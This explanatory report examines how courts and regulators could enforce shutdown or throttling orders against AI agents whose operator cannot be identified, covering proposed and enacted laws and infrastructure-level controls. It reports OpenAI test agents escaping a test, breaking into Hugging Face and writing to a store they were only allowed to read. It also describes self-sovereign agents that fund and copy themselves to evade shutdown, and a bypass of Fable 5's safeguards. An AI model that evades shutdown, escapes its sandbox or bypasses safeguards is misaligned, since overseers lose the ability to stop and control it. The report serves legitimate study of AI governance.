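# Enforcing AI shutdown and throttling orders when no operator can be identified

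## What a shutdown order needs in order to work

A shutdown order is an instruction from a court or public authority to end an AI system's operation. A throttling order leaves the system running but reduces its speed, computing power, access or permitted actions. Suspension lies between the two, because the system stops but whoever stopped it keeps everything needed to restart it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists all three among the measures regulators could demand of large AI companies.

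Every shutdown or throttling order is directed at somebody, usually the operator (the person or organisation that runs the system and could change or stop it) or the company that built it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that every major framework for governing AI assumes such a party exists, from the European Union's AI Act to the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for themselves. Orders become difficult to enforce when the authorities cannot find such a party, or when they find someone who has no power over the running system.

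### Services and artifacts

An AI model is a large file of weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and a computer has to load that file and calculate with it whenever the model produces anything. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, such as by using accounts, calling tools or spending money. Engineers call this software the harness, and it holds the agent's instructions, memory and permissions. Hu and Rong repeat the engineers' formula, "Agent = Model + Harness". Each part can easily be changed separately. Someone with a working harness can put a different model behind it, or can change how the agent behaves by reconfiguring the harness, which can be done in hours without training anything.

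Enforcement depends heavily on who holds the weights. If a provider keeps them on machines it controls and users connect from outside, the system is a service, and that one company can slow, restrict or end it for everyone. An artifact is a copy of model weights or agent software that its holder can run without the maker's help. The main examples are open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose makers publish the weights for download. The maker of an artifact can stop publishing it but cannot recall the copies. Modified versions appear within days of a release, and a small desktop computer can run a compressed model of 27 billion parameters without any cloud company knowing.

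The same weights can be a service in one place and an artifact in another. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can obey an order to stop, but an identical copy on a private computer will keep running. Nobody could carry out an order to shut down an open-weight model everywhere, but the owner of particular machines can shut down the copy on them. Even then, stopping the process does not delete the file. Shutting down an artifact is often closer to suspending it, because anyone who kept the weights and the harness can start it again.

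### The four conditions

Hu and Rong set out four things that any rule addressed to a person presupposes. Applied to an order to stop or slow an AI system, they come to this:

1. Identifiability. There is a person or organisation to whom the authority can direct the order.
2. Detectability. The authority can observe whether the recipient obeyed.
3. Jurisdictional authority. The authority has lawful power over that recipient.
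4. Responsiveness. The recipient can understand the order and act on it, and acting on it changes what the system does.

The last condition fails if the recipient refuses to obey, but also if the recipient cooperates fully and the system keeps running. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, stress that lawful power is separate from practical power, borrowing the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority and control. For example, a court may have authority over a founder who has no control over the code. A server's owner controls what runs on it, even if no court has authority over the owner.

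Hu and Rong argue that lawmakers cannot escape these conditions by acting earlier, with licences, certification or a duty to build in an off switch, because such rules are still instructions to a person, who has to exist and comply. That seems right, though an early duty needs a recipient when the system is launched, which may be years before the harm.

The case against detectability is weaker than the others. The worry comes from trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. Hu and Rong say that such hardware defeats observation even by the machine's administrator. It is meant to hide the contents of the computation, but the host can still see whether the sealed program is running. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this technology as used for AI agents, mentions that other information may leak, such as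 which tool an agent called, when it delegated a task and how many rounds a piece of work took. An inspector with the host's help could therefore confirm that a machine has stopped, and could probably tell whether an agent has slowed down. Confirming that a sealed agent has given up one forbidden kind of task is harder. Inspecting one machine also cannot rule out a second copy running elsewhere, whether the artifact is sealed or not.

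### Five situations with no operator

People use "no identifiable operator" for at least five situations, and these break different conditions.

In the simplest case, an operator exists and could stop the system tonight, and the only missing requirement is that nobody can identify them. Often the operator is visible only as an address on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly. Investigators can trace the address's payments without learning who owns it. Hu and Rong note that courts have tried serving papers on such people by sending a digital token to the address. This may well deliver the message, but the court still does not know whom to punish if the message goes unanswered.

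An operator that has died or dissolved may still be known by name. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design piece built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, describes agents on a blockchain whose owner has died, has lost the cryptographic keys that give access, or was a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that governs itself by votes attached to tokens) whose members drifted away. The agent goes on trading because nothing on the blockchain registers the change. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent that finds its own funding, pays its own server costs and does harm years after its owner's death. Both are thought experiments.

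When an operator dies or dissolves, no one is left to receive the order, so identifiability fails in the sense that counts, unless an heir or liquidator takes over the passwords along with the estate. An owner who has lost the keys is alive, known and perhaps eager to help, but cannot carry out the order, so responsiveness fails instead. Nor can the authorities simply wait for the money to run out, because that would only suspend the agent, in the terms used above. As Hu and Fangting put it, an agent of this kind can only go bankrupt. It freezes when its wallet cannot cover the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet.

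An operator may also be known, alive and capable, but outside the court's jurisdiction. Leibo and colleagues compare such operators to ship owners, who may be foreign nationals or may hide behind shell companies in a country that will not cooperate. The missing condition is jurisdictional authority, although enough layers of shell companies will also remove identifiability. Operations can also move after a ban. Hu and Rong point to Bitcoin mining, which migrated to more permissive countries when China banned it in 2021.

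Sometimes there are too many operators. Several people may hold keys to a shared wallet that needs a minimum number of signatures, or thousands of token holders may decide by vote. Each of them may be identifiable, but an order to any one fails on responsiveness because that person cannot stop the system alone. An order would work if it reached enough of them. Suppose an agent stops only when three of five key-holders sign, but one is anonymous and two live in countries that ignore the court. The court can then compel only two people, one fewer than it needs. *Sovereign Agents* describes a looser version, in which responsibility spreads over designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern a protocol and those with money in it. This is harder for a court to deal with than a shared wallet because there is no fixed number of signatures to collect.

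Finally, the operator may be absent by design. A self-sovereign agent holds its own funds and credentials, pays for its own computing and has no human with power to override it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires four properties of such a system: it works without real-time oversight, earns and spends enough to keep running, can move or copy itself to new machines, and adapts when conditions change. Identifiability and responsiveness can then fail together, because there is no operator. Even if the person who launched the agent is known, summoning them achieves nothing because they cannot override it.

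One way to build such an arrangement is with a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written. After launch, nobody, including its author, can change or end it unless the author wrote that power into it. In that sense, somebody decided that there would be no operator. Agents without an operator are also still mostly a prospect. Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term, but they acknowledged in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign ones did not yet exist. They count projects such as Spore.fun, whose agents hold wallets and produce successors, as partial attempts.

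### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

Hu and Rong group these failures into two gaps. In the accountability gap, no responsible party can be identified. In the incapacitation gap, the authorities have identified a party, but ordering that party to act does not change the running system.

Either can occur without the other. An anonymous person's agent on an ordinary rented server presents only an accountability gap. The authorities cannot identify the operator, but the operator or the company that owns the server could still switch the agent off. For the reverse case, Hu and Rong use an example from outside AI, the cryptocurrency-mixing program Tornado Cash, which kept processing transactions after a court had sentenced one of its founders to prison.

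The two terms do not properly cover one of the five situations, in which the operator is known and could stop the system by obeying the order, but lives beyond the court's reach. The court has no means to compel that operator to obey. Hu and Rong mention the lack of a jurisdiction when they describe the extreme form of the accountability gap, but for enforcement it is better to treat the two problems separately, because identifying an operator and getting another country to act against them are different tasks.

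An incapacitation gap is always relative to a particular person. The owner of a data centre may be able to stop a system in a minute even if the system's own founder cannot. This is a larger problem for their conclusion that either gap is enough to defeat governance that works by addressing people. The conclusion is true for the operator almost by definition, but it does not follow for everyone else. Each case therefore requires establishing which people the system still depends on.

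### One agent, three set-ups

Suppose an agent takes small freelance jobs online and starts sending its customers false invoices. A court wants to stop it, but nobody knows who runs it.

If the agent uses a company's hosted model, the missing operator hardly matters at first. The harness may be anywhere, but each decision passes through the model company's machines, and that company can close the account, limit the number of requests or disable a particular function. Qu and colleagues put such agents on the lowest of their four levels of independence, where revoking the credentials is enough to stop them. But the model company does not control the harness, so an operator who is still around can connect it to another model under another name.

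If the same agent runs on an open-weight model in a rented cloud, sending the order to the model's maker is no longer useful, because the maker has no connection to the running copy. The useful recipient is now the cloud company, which can end the process or give it less computing power. Its controls are cruder than a model company's because it does not shape the model's answers. The agent is also easier to restart elsewhere than in the previous case, because anyone can download the weights.

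In the hardest case, the open-weight model runs inside a trusted execution environment and the agent has its own wallet. This hardware-protected environment isolates the program from the rest of the machine and produces a signed proof, called remote attestation, that lets outsiders check which code is running inside. If the agent generates its wallet keys inside this environment, nobody can extract them or sign in its place, not even the person who launched it. If the launcher kept no override, finding that person would not help the court enforce its order.

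The host keeps some control over a sealed machine. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, a widely used system of this type, seals a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) models what a hostile host with full privileges can do to the sealed virtual machine, or guest. In that model, the host cannot directly modify the guest's protected state, but it can start, pause and terminate the guest.

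The same work states availability as two requirements. The first protects the host. If the guest v is running at some step i, then at that step or a later one the hypervisor h must be running again:

curr(mᵢ) = v ⇒ ∃ j ≥ i : curr(mⱼ) = h

A guest therefore cannot keep the processor forever. The second requirement would ensure that a guest that is ready to run eventually gets its turn. According to the paper, no design of this type can guarantee this against an untrusted hypervisor, because the hypervisor decides when each program runs and can delay or suppress the guest for as long as it likes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* likewise lists denial of service and resource starvation among the weaknesses of such systems. Security engineers regard this as a defect, but for a court it means that the host can carry out both a shutdown order and a crude throttling order without seeing inside the guest.

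| Set-up | Who could be commanded | What obedience would achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's hosted model | The operator, if found | Ends the agent and any attempt to rebuild it |
| | The model company | Stops or slows the agent at once, or disables single functions; the operator can move the harness to another model |
| Open-weight model in a rented cloud | The operator, if found | Ends the agent and removes the operator's copies |
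| | The maker of the weights | Ends the maker's own downloads; the running agent does not change |
| | The cloud company | Stops or slows this copy; the operator can restart it elsewhere |
| Open-weight model in a trusted execution environment, with its own wallet | The person who launched it, if found | Nothing, if that person kept no override |
| | The maker of the weights | Ends the maker's own downloads; the running agent does not change |
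| | The host of the sealed machine | Pauses, slows or ends this copy; cannot read it, alter it or take its money |

A smart contract would make the sealed version harder to stop, but only in part. Many computers run each smart contract in parallel, so no single host can end it. That also makes it a poor place to run a model. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work that combines blockchains with AI, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain that every validating computer has to repeat every calculation, which is so expensive that heavy computation has to happen off the blockchain. The agent's money and some of its rules may then be out of everyone's reach while the model still runs on a machine that somebody owns. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent with its own wallet is still subject to human control, since others can shut down the models or infrastructure it needs.

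How effective the host's compliance is depends on whether the agent can run elsewhere. Qu and colleagues distinguish an agent that has its own money but runs on only one machine, and so stops when that machine does, from one that can rent new machines and copy itself onto them, and so can survive the loss of any single host. It also matters who the host is. A large cloud company has a legal department and an address. On a decentralised computing market, where anyone may offer a machine and software matches buyers to sellers, the host may be as anonymous as the operator or live in the same uncooperative country, so the court has to assess the four conditions again for the host.

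## Placing the duty on the developer or provider

A legislature can prepare for cases where no operator can be identified by requiring a company that is about to release a powerful model to build the means of stopping it, show that they work, and use them when an official gives the order. Such a company has a name, an address and a bank account, and it usually holds the only copies of the weights. If an unidentified person later runs a harmful agent on the model, the authorities can have the company cut the agent off before they look for that person.

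This should be done early because an order cannot create a capability that nobody built. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives some evidence for this from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had language models from two rival laboratories independently classify 1,400 incidents, recording what stopped each system and what could have stopped it. After he removed cases where AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, and in 632 of those a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing. In 506 cases, legal authority was missing even though the technical means existed. The pattern reversed for agentic systems, where 30 of 35 cases lacked the technical means.

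That last figure supports a duty to build only weakly, because just six of the 30 cases involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. Perez treats this breakdown as exploratory and warns that the two models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it.

The same data suggest that the company is a sensible party to bind. The system was stopped in 241 incidents, and the most common mechanism, with 76 cases, was a private decision such as a developer withdrawing its product. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016. But these companies acted by choice. Perez found that in their published safety policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise in some circumstances to delay or withhold development or release, but say nothing about stopping a model already running.

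### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give powers over large AI systems to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A company would have to meet three tests to fall under it:

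1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the technology available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism".
3. Together with its affiliates, it took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Because the threshold is set in dollars, the computing power needed to reach it grows as prices fall, although the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

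The three tests do not depend on who trained the model, although supporters describe this as a duty on developers. The duty would apply to a cloud company that earns enough from serving somebody else's model, but not to a developer that never offers access to its own model.

The Secretary would have to make a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), terminate users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. Throttling appears in a separate list of graduated measures that the Secretary must only consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The press release that announced the bill, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents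 the ability to throttle as a requirement, which goes further than the bill's text. An emergency order could demand any proportionate action, so the Secretary might order a company to throttle a system even if no rule had required the company to prepare for it.

Suspending a pattern of use is the most helpful of these measures when nobody knows who the operator is. Consider again the freelance agent that sends false invoices. If it runs on a hosted model, the company could block requests that look like its requests, whatever account they come from and whoever is behind them. Companies would have to maintain this capability for ordinary violations of law or of their terms of service. The Secretary's power to order its use is narrower, because it depends on a determination that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

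- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or sabotage of it;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

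None of these would cover invoice fraud by one small agent. The list also excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. It is therefore arguable whether it covers one of the incidents the sponsors cite, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the company Hugging Face.

The references to intention cause a further difficulty when the operator is missing. If an anonymous operator tells an agent to attack a bank and it does, the operator intended the attack but the developer did not, and the bill does not specify whose intention counts. Officials could rely on the developer's intention. But if the courts decided that the operator's mattered too, the government would have to establish what somebody it could not find had intended.

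A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers, so the company must carry out the order itself. Because the company keeps the weights, even a "shutdown" under this bill is a suspension in the sense used earlier.

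American regulators have sometimes gone further against a known company. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models it had built with face data from users who had not properly consented. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that an outsider cannot easily check such a statement, because anyone with access can copy weights quickly.

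The appeal process favours the government at first. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order or failing to carry out the duties that follow one. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days.

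The bill had made little progress by early October 2026, when Perez recorded that it was with the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. Moran was its only co-sponsor.

### Copies outside the company's control

The bill fits a hosted service well, but much less well once somebody else has the weights.

If a company only publishes an open-weight model for download, it offers neither a programmatic interface nor a hosted service. A download is probably not a "similar mechanism" either, because the provider keeps control of access under the two listed mechanisms but not after a download. The company may also not meet the other tests if it does not run the model itself and earns little from giving it away. It would then have no duty under the bill, however much the training cost.

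A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells hosted access could be covered, but the text is ambiguous about how far its duty extends. The company must be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". If this means only the inference that the company runs, the duty does not extend to copies on other people's machines. If it means all inference with the company's model, no publisher of open weights could comply, and the duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights for companies above the revenue threshold. The narrower reading is more natural because the capabilities listed next to this one concern users' access, which only a host can control.

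When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make model weights available, so a later rule might cover more publishers. It could change what companies release in future, but not what people have already downloaded.

A modified model is probably still covered technology. A fine-tuned version, which somebody has trained a little further, depends on the original's expensive training, and the bill includes systems that incorporate a covered technology. It is again difficult to find a recipient for the order. A large company that sells access to a modified model can meet the three tests, but a hobbyist or a small hosting business cannot.

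California's AI Transparency Act already deals directly with modified systems. A provider that learns a licensee has removed a system's ability to include the required disclosures in its output must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and public lawyers can sue to enforce this. This approach requires an identifiable licensee, and it doesn't stop anyone else from running the system.

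If somebody steals the weights of a covered model, the bill still covers the developer but almost certainly not the thief. The bill lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, but it does not list theft by a human. In both cases the emergency order would go to the developer, which could stop every copy on its own machines without affecting the escaped or stolen one. This incapacitation gap can exist even when the developer is entirely willing to help.

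These limits might give a company a reason to publish its weights and leave hosting to others. The incentive is probably weak for now, because the duty applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology, and few would give up that revenue to avoid maintaining an off switch.

### SB 1047 and California's second attempt

California's legislature had tried to impose a similar duty two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. According to the official digest in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, developers would have needed this capability before they began to train a covered model. They would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. A separate provision would have required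 the same capability of operators of computing clusters.

SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered the training run, the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. It excluded modified copies on other people's computers. This made compliance possible, because developers did not have to control those copies, but the bill could not have stopped an open-weight model after publication. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

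Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order told state agencies to report by 16 November whether a kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), but did not impose one. Under the resulting recommendations, developers of large systems would demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and state officials would have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

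According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control before issuing the proposed order. The order would take effect at once, although a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

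Accounts differ about when the power would apply. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes it as a power over companies that refuse to contain a system. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* says it would apply when the developer "cannot or will not" do so. An order can change the behaviour of a developer that will not act, but if the developer cannot act, the state must order someone else to, such as the company whose machines are running the system.

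None of this is law. On 23 November 2026 Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December.

### Stop provisions in the EU, Korea and Vietnam

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that a human overseer can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include some used in employment and education. The overseer works for the deployer, the organisation using the system, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

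Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. Perez criticises this because the regulated party judges for itself whether the duty has been triggered. The provider also writes the instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way to find the risks.

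Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which can underlie many different products. A provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This puts pressure on a known company, but withdrawing an open-weight model would end only the official downloads.

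Modification complicates the European scheme further, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, mainly to help it show that the system complies with the Act. Perez notes that responsibility can therefore move to a company less able to stop the system. If the model is hosted, the original provider may still operate the machines it runs on.

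South Korea has a broader power in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Under article 60(3), which dates from 2020, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, a provider or a user, who must comply unless they have good cause not to. Including users matters for open-weight models, because the person running a copy may be the only one who can stop it. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown capability, so even when it finds the right person, the system may have no convenient way to be stopped.

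Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a business to stop or correct a violation. Such an order could make a company stop offering a system, but the process would be slow in an emergency.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension or recall when necessary. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can still have a system suspended or terminated if they decide that it risks causing serious harm.

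Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, the two Korean acts and the Vietnamese law. Only the EU's act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four cover other kinds of stop. The Chinese rules, for example, let regulators order a company to suspend its service.

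The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how much the law provides. The forty include thirteen similar American statutes about companion chatbots, as well as technical standards and voluntary company policies that nobody would expect to be binding. Counting the chatbot statutes as one entry and keeping only national and regional instruments gives seven out of sixteen. The smaller figure, three, is more informative about enforcement, and two of those three leave stopping the system at least partly to whoever is using it.

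| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | Effect on a copy that a stranger runs | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Companies that operate and offer a very large model and earn at least $500 million from it | Keep the ability to stop it; obey emergency orders | None, unless the stranger is also a covered company | In a House subcommittee in October 2026 |
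| SB 1047, California | Developers of the most powerful models | Be able to stop training, the model and the derivatives they control | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(e) | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in a means of stopping | The person running the copy controls any stop button | Enacted; duties apply in stages |
| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Suspend their own use if they see a risk | Binds the stranger if the copy is part of a high-risk system | Enacted; duties apply in stages |
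| EU AI Act, article 93(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models | Restrict, withdraw or recall at the Commission's request | Ends official downloads; the copy keeps running | Enacted; duties apply in stages |
| Korean informatization act, article 60(3) | Any developer, provider or user who receives a request | Activate emergency shutdown unless there is good cause not to | Binds the stranger once officials find them | In force |
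| Korean AI act, article 40(3) | Businesses that develop or provide AI | Cease or correct a violation | None if the stranger is a private user | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnamese AI law, article 12 | Developers and providers | Fix, suspend or recall after a serious incident | Little, if the developer cannot reach the copy | In force since March 2026 |
| Proposal following California's executive order | Developers of large systems | Demonstrate a shutdown capability; obey emergency orders | None through the developer | Draft legislation in November 2026 |

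The fourth column mostly depends on whether a duty falls on the maker or the user. If the weights leave the maker's control, the maker's duty does not pass to whoever runs the copy. A duty on users does cover whoever runs it, but officials have to find that user before they can enforce the duty.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the United States government showed how quickly it can stop an AI model when it knows whom to contact. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. The public version had classifiers that screened requests and sent those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

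On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The government was concerned about a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

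The stop was fast because all four conditions for an effective order were met. The government could identify Anthropic and had power over it, Anthropic controlled the machines, and anyone could see whether the models were still available. Although the order was about foreign nationals, it also cut off American users for more than two weeks. The user-level controls in the AI Kill Switch Act would not have prevented this on their own, because a company that can suspend any account still needs to know which accounts belong to foreign nationals.

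Lieu's office presents the bill as a remedy for this episode, in which the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law". The bill would provide a clearer procedure, but an emergency order probably would not have been available. A user who gets around a model's safeguards has not made the model resist shutdown or conceal its actions, and there were no reported deaths or losses on the scale the bill requires. Officials would have had to argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal, which is a poor description of a model doing what its user asked.

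### Objections to the stop powers

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The government did not disclose a specific national-security finding, publish the directive, or state its legal basis.

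The AI Kill Switch Act addresses part of this complaint. It names the official who decides, lists the grounds, requires a report to Congress, and allows judicial review. But the company has to stop before it can contest the order. If an outage lasts as long as the one in June, a court could easily rule after the service has returned and customers have already borne the losses.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* also raises concerns about vague grounds for an order, both in California's proposal and in the SAFE AI Act, for which three members of Congress released an outline on 19 November 2026. The outline would allow officials to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI observes that officials would have to make this judgement under pressure. The Kill Switch Act is more specific, but its precision may have excluded the Fable 5 case.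 Legislators have to choose between a list that misses some emergencies and a general standard that gives officials more discretion.

Attackers would also like to use an off switch. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who plausibly asks can be "commandeered as easily as halted". He would have companies authenticate each command, check the sender's authority to give it, and keep the mechanism out of the agent's reach. The Kill Switch Act leaves such details to later rules and voluntary standards. Even a genuine stop command can do harm if a hospital or power company depends on the model, so the bill has the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

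Supporters of the bill deny that these powers would slow the industry down. When the sponsors introduced it, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." In his view, developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. He may be right, but he offered no figures, and companies could build such controls for commercial reasons without a law. His argument explains why a company would want these controls better than it explains why the company would want the government to have power over them. To justify the government's role, supporters cite public safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that has escaped human control.

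When an agent has no identifiable operator, the more serious weakness is that the provider does not control the harness. Even after the model stops, other services may carry out instructions the agent has already sent. Perez found no instrument that provides for halting an agent at several points at once. If the operator moves the harness to another model, that model may well be open-weight, and a duty on the provider does not reach open-weight models.

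## Commanding the suppliers of computing, accounts and money

An operator who moves to an open-weight model no longer needs the model's maker, but still needs a computer powerful enough to run the model, a network connection, accounts on the sites where the agent works, and a way to pay for all this. An agent that works for nobody needs the same things. The businesses that supply them usually have an address and a reputation to protect. If the authorities cannot find the operator, they can order these suppliers to stop serving the agent.

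The case for commanding suppliers is strong because the authorities do not have to find out who launched the agent, obtain its keys or understand its code. The agent also needs computing, accounts and money, so completely losing any one of them will stop it, although prepaid computing may keep it running for a while after its money runs out.

Suppliers already stop AI systems sometimes. Of the 241 stops in Perez's study of AI incidents, 34 came from infrastructure companies, slightly more than the 32 from technical controls in the system itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face ended the intrusion before anyone there knew whose agents they were. OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. But shutting an agent out of one company's machines protects only that company, and an order can end the agent only if it reaches a supplier the agent cannot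 replace.

### What each supplier can see, cut and slow

A cloud company knows which account rents a machine, how the customer pays, where the customer connects from and how hard the machine is working, but it often does not know what the work is. A language model puts much the same load on a machine whether it is tutoring schoolchildren or writing false invoices. Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper based on interviews and workshops with practitioners, that service providers have relied on identifiable actors and clear user intent, and that agents strain both assumptions. An order to a cloud company therefore has to name an account or a machine. The company can then end the process, or set a quota on how many machines the account may rent. A quota reduces the agent's harmless work along with its harmful work, because the company cannot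 tell them apart.

Some companies sell access to open-weight models that others made. They process the requests and answers themselves, so they can block a particular kind of request. They can also set a rate limit, which caps an account's requests per minute. This would badly slow an agent that needs thousands of model calls to attack a network, but would hardly affect one that needs a dozen to write a convincing fraudulent email.

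A network company usually carries encrypted traffic, so it sees addresses and volumes but not contents. It can disconnect a customer or block an address. Slowing the connection is less effective, because an agent's commands are mostly short pieces of text. If an agent runs on a privately owned computer, the network and electricity companies may be the only suppliers left. China's internet regulator has a power of this type. Under article 20 of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, it can have other bodies take technical measures against a service from abroad.

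A company that runs a gateway, which carries an agent's requests to its tools, can see more, including which tool the agent is calling. Perez cites a proposal to give agents separate channels, which a company could close without disconnecting any people.

Email services, job marketplaces and other companies that provide accounts can see what the agent does under its own name, and they hear from the people it has harmed. They can suspend the account or limit how many messages it sends in a day. But a new account is often cheap and quick to open, which weakens these measures.

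Banks and payment companies can see who pays whom and how much. They can freeze an account or cap its daily spending, which slows the agent's other activities by limiting what it can rent. Perez also recommends delaying certain actions before they become irreversible. The law could require a bank to hold a transfer before settling it, or a storage company to keep a deleted file recoverable for a set period. He would limit this to cases where the potential harm justifies the wait. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids most of these controls because no bank holds the money, but the agent still has to find someone who will accept the currency or exchange it.

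The payment company may be the best place to start with the freelance agent that sends false invoices. If the company blocks the victims' payments, the agent gets no money from the fraud, however many machines it can rent.

### Perez's emergency power over infrastructure

Perez identifies six places, or sites, where someone could halt a running agent. Stopping it at any one of them leaves something behind.

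| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Model provider | Instructions that the agent has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | The option of starting the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with its earlier requests to tools still in progress |
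| The processors in those servers | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere |

The July incident revealed another site, a shared store of software components. OpenAI's agents used it to communicate with each other, although they were supposed to be able to read it but not change it.

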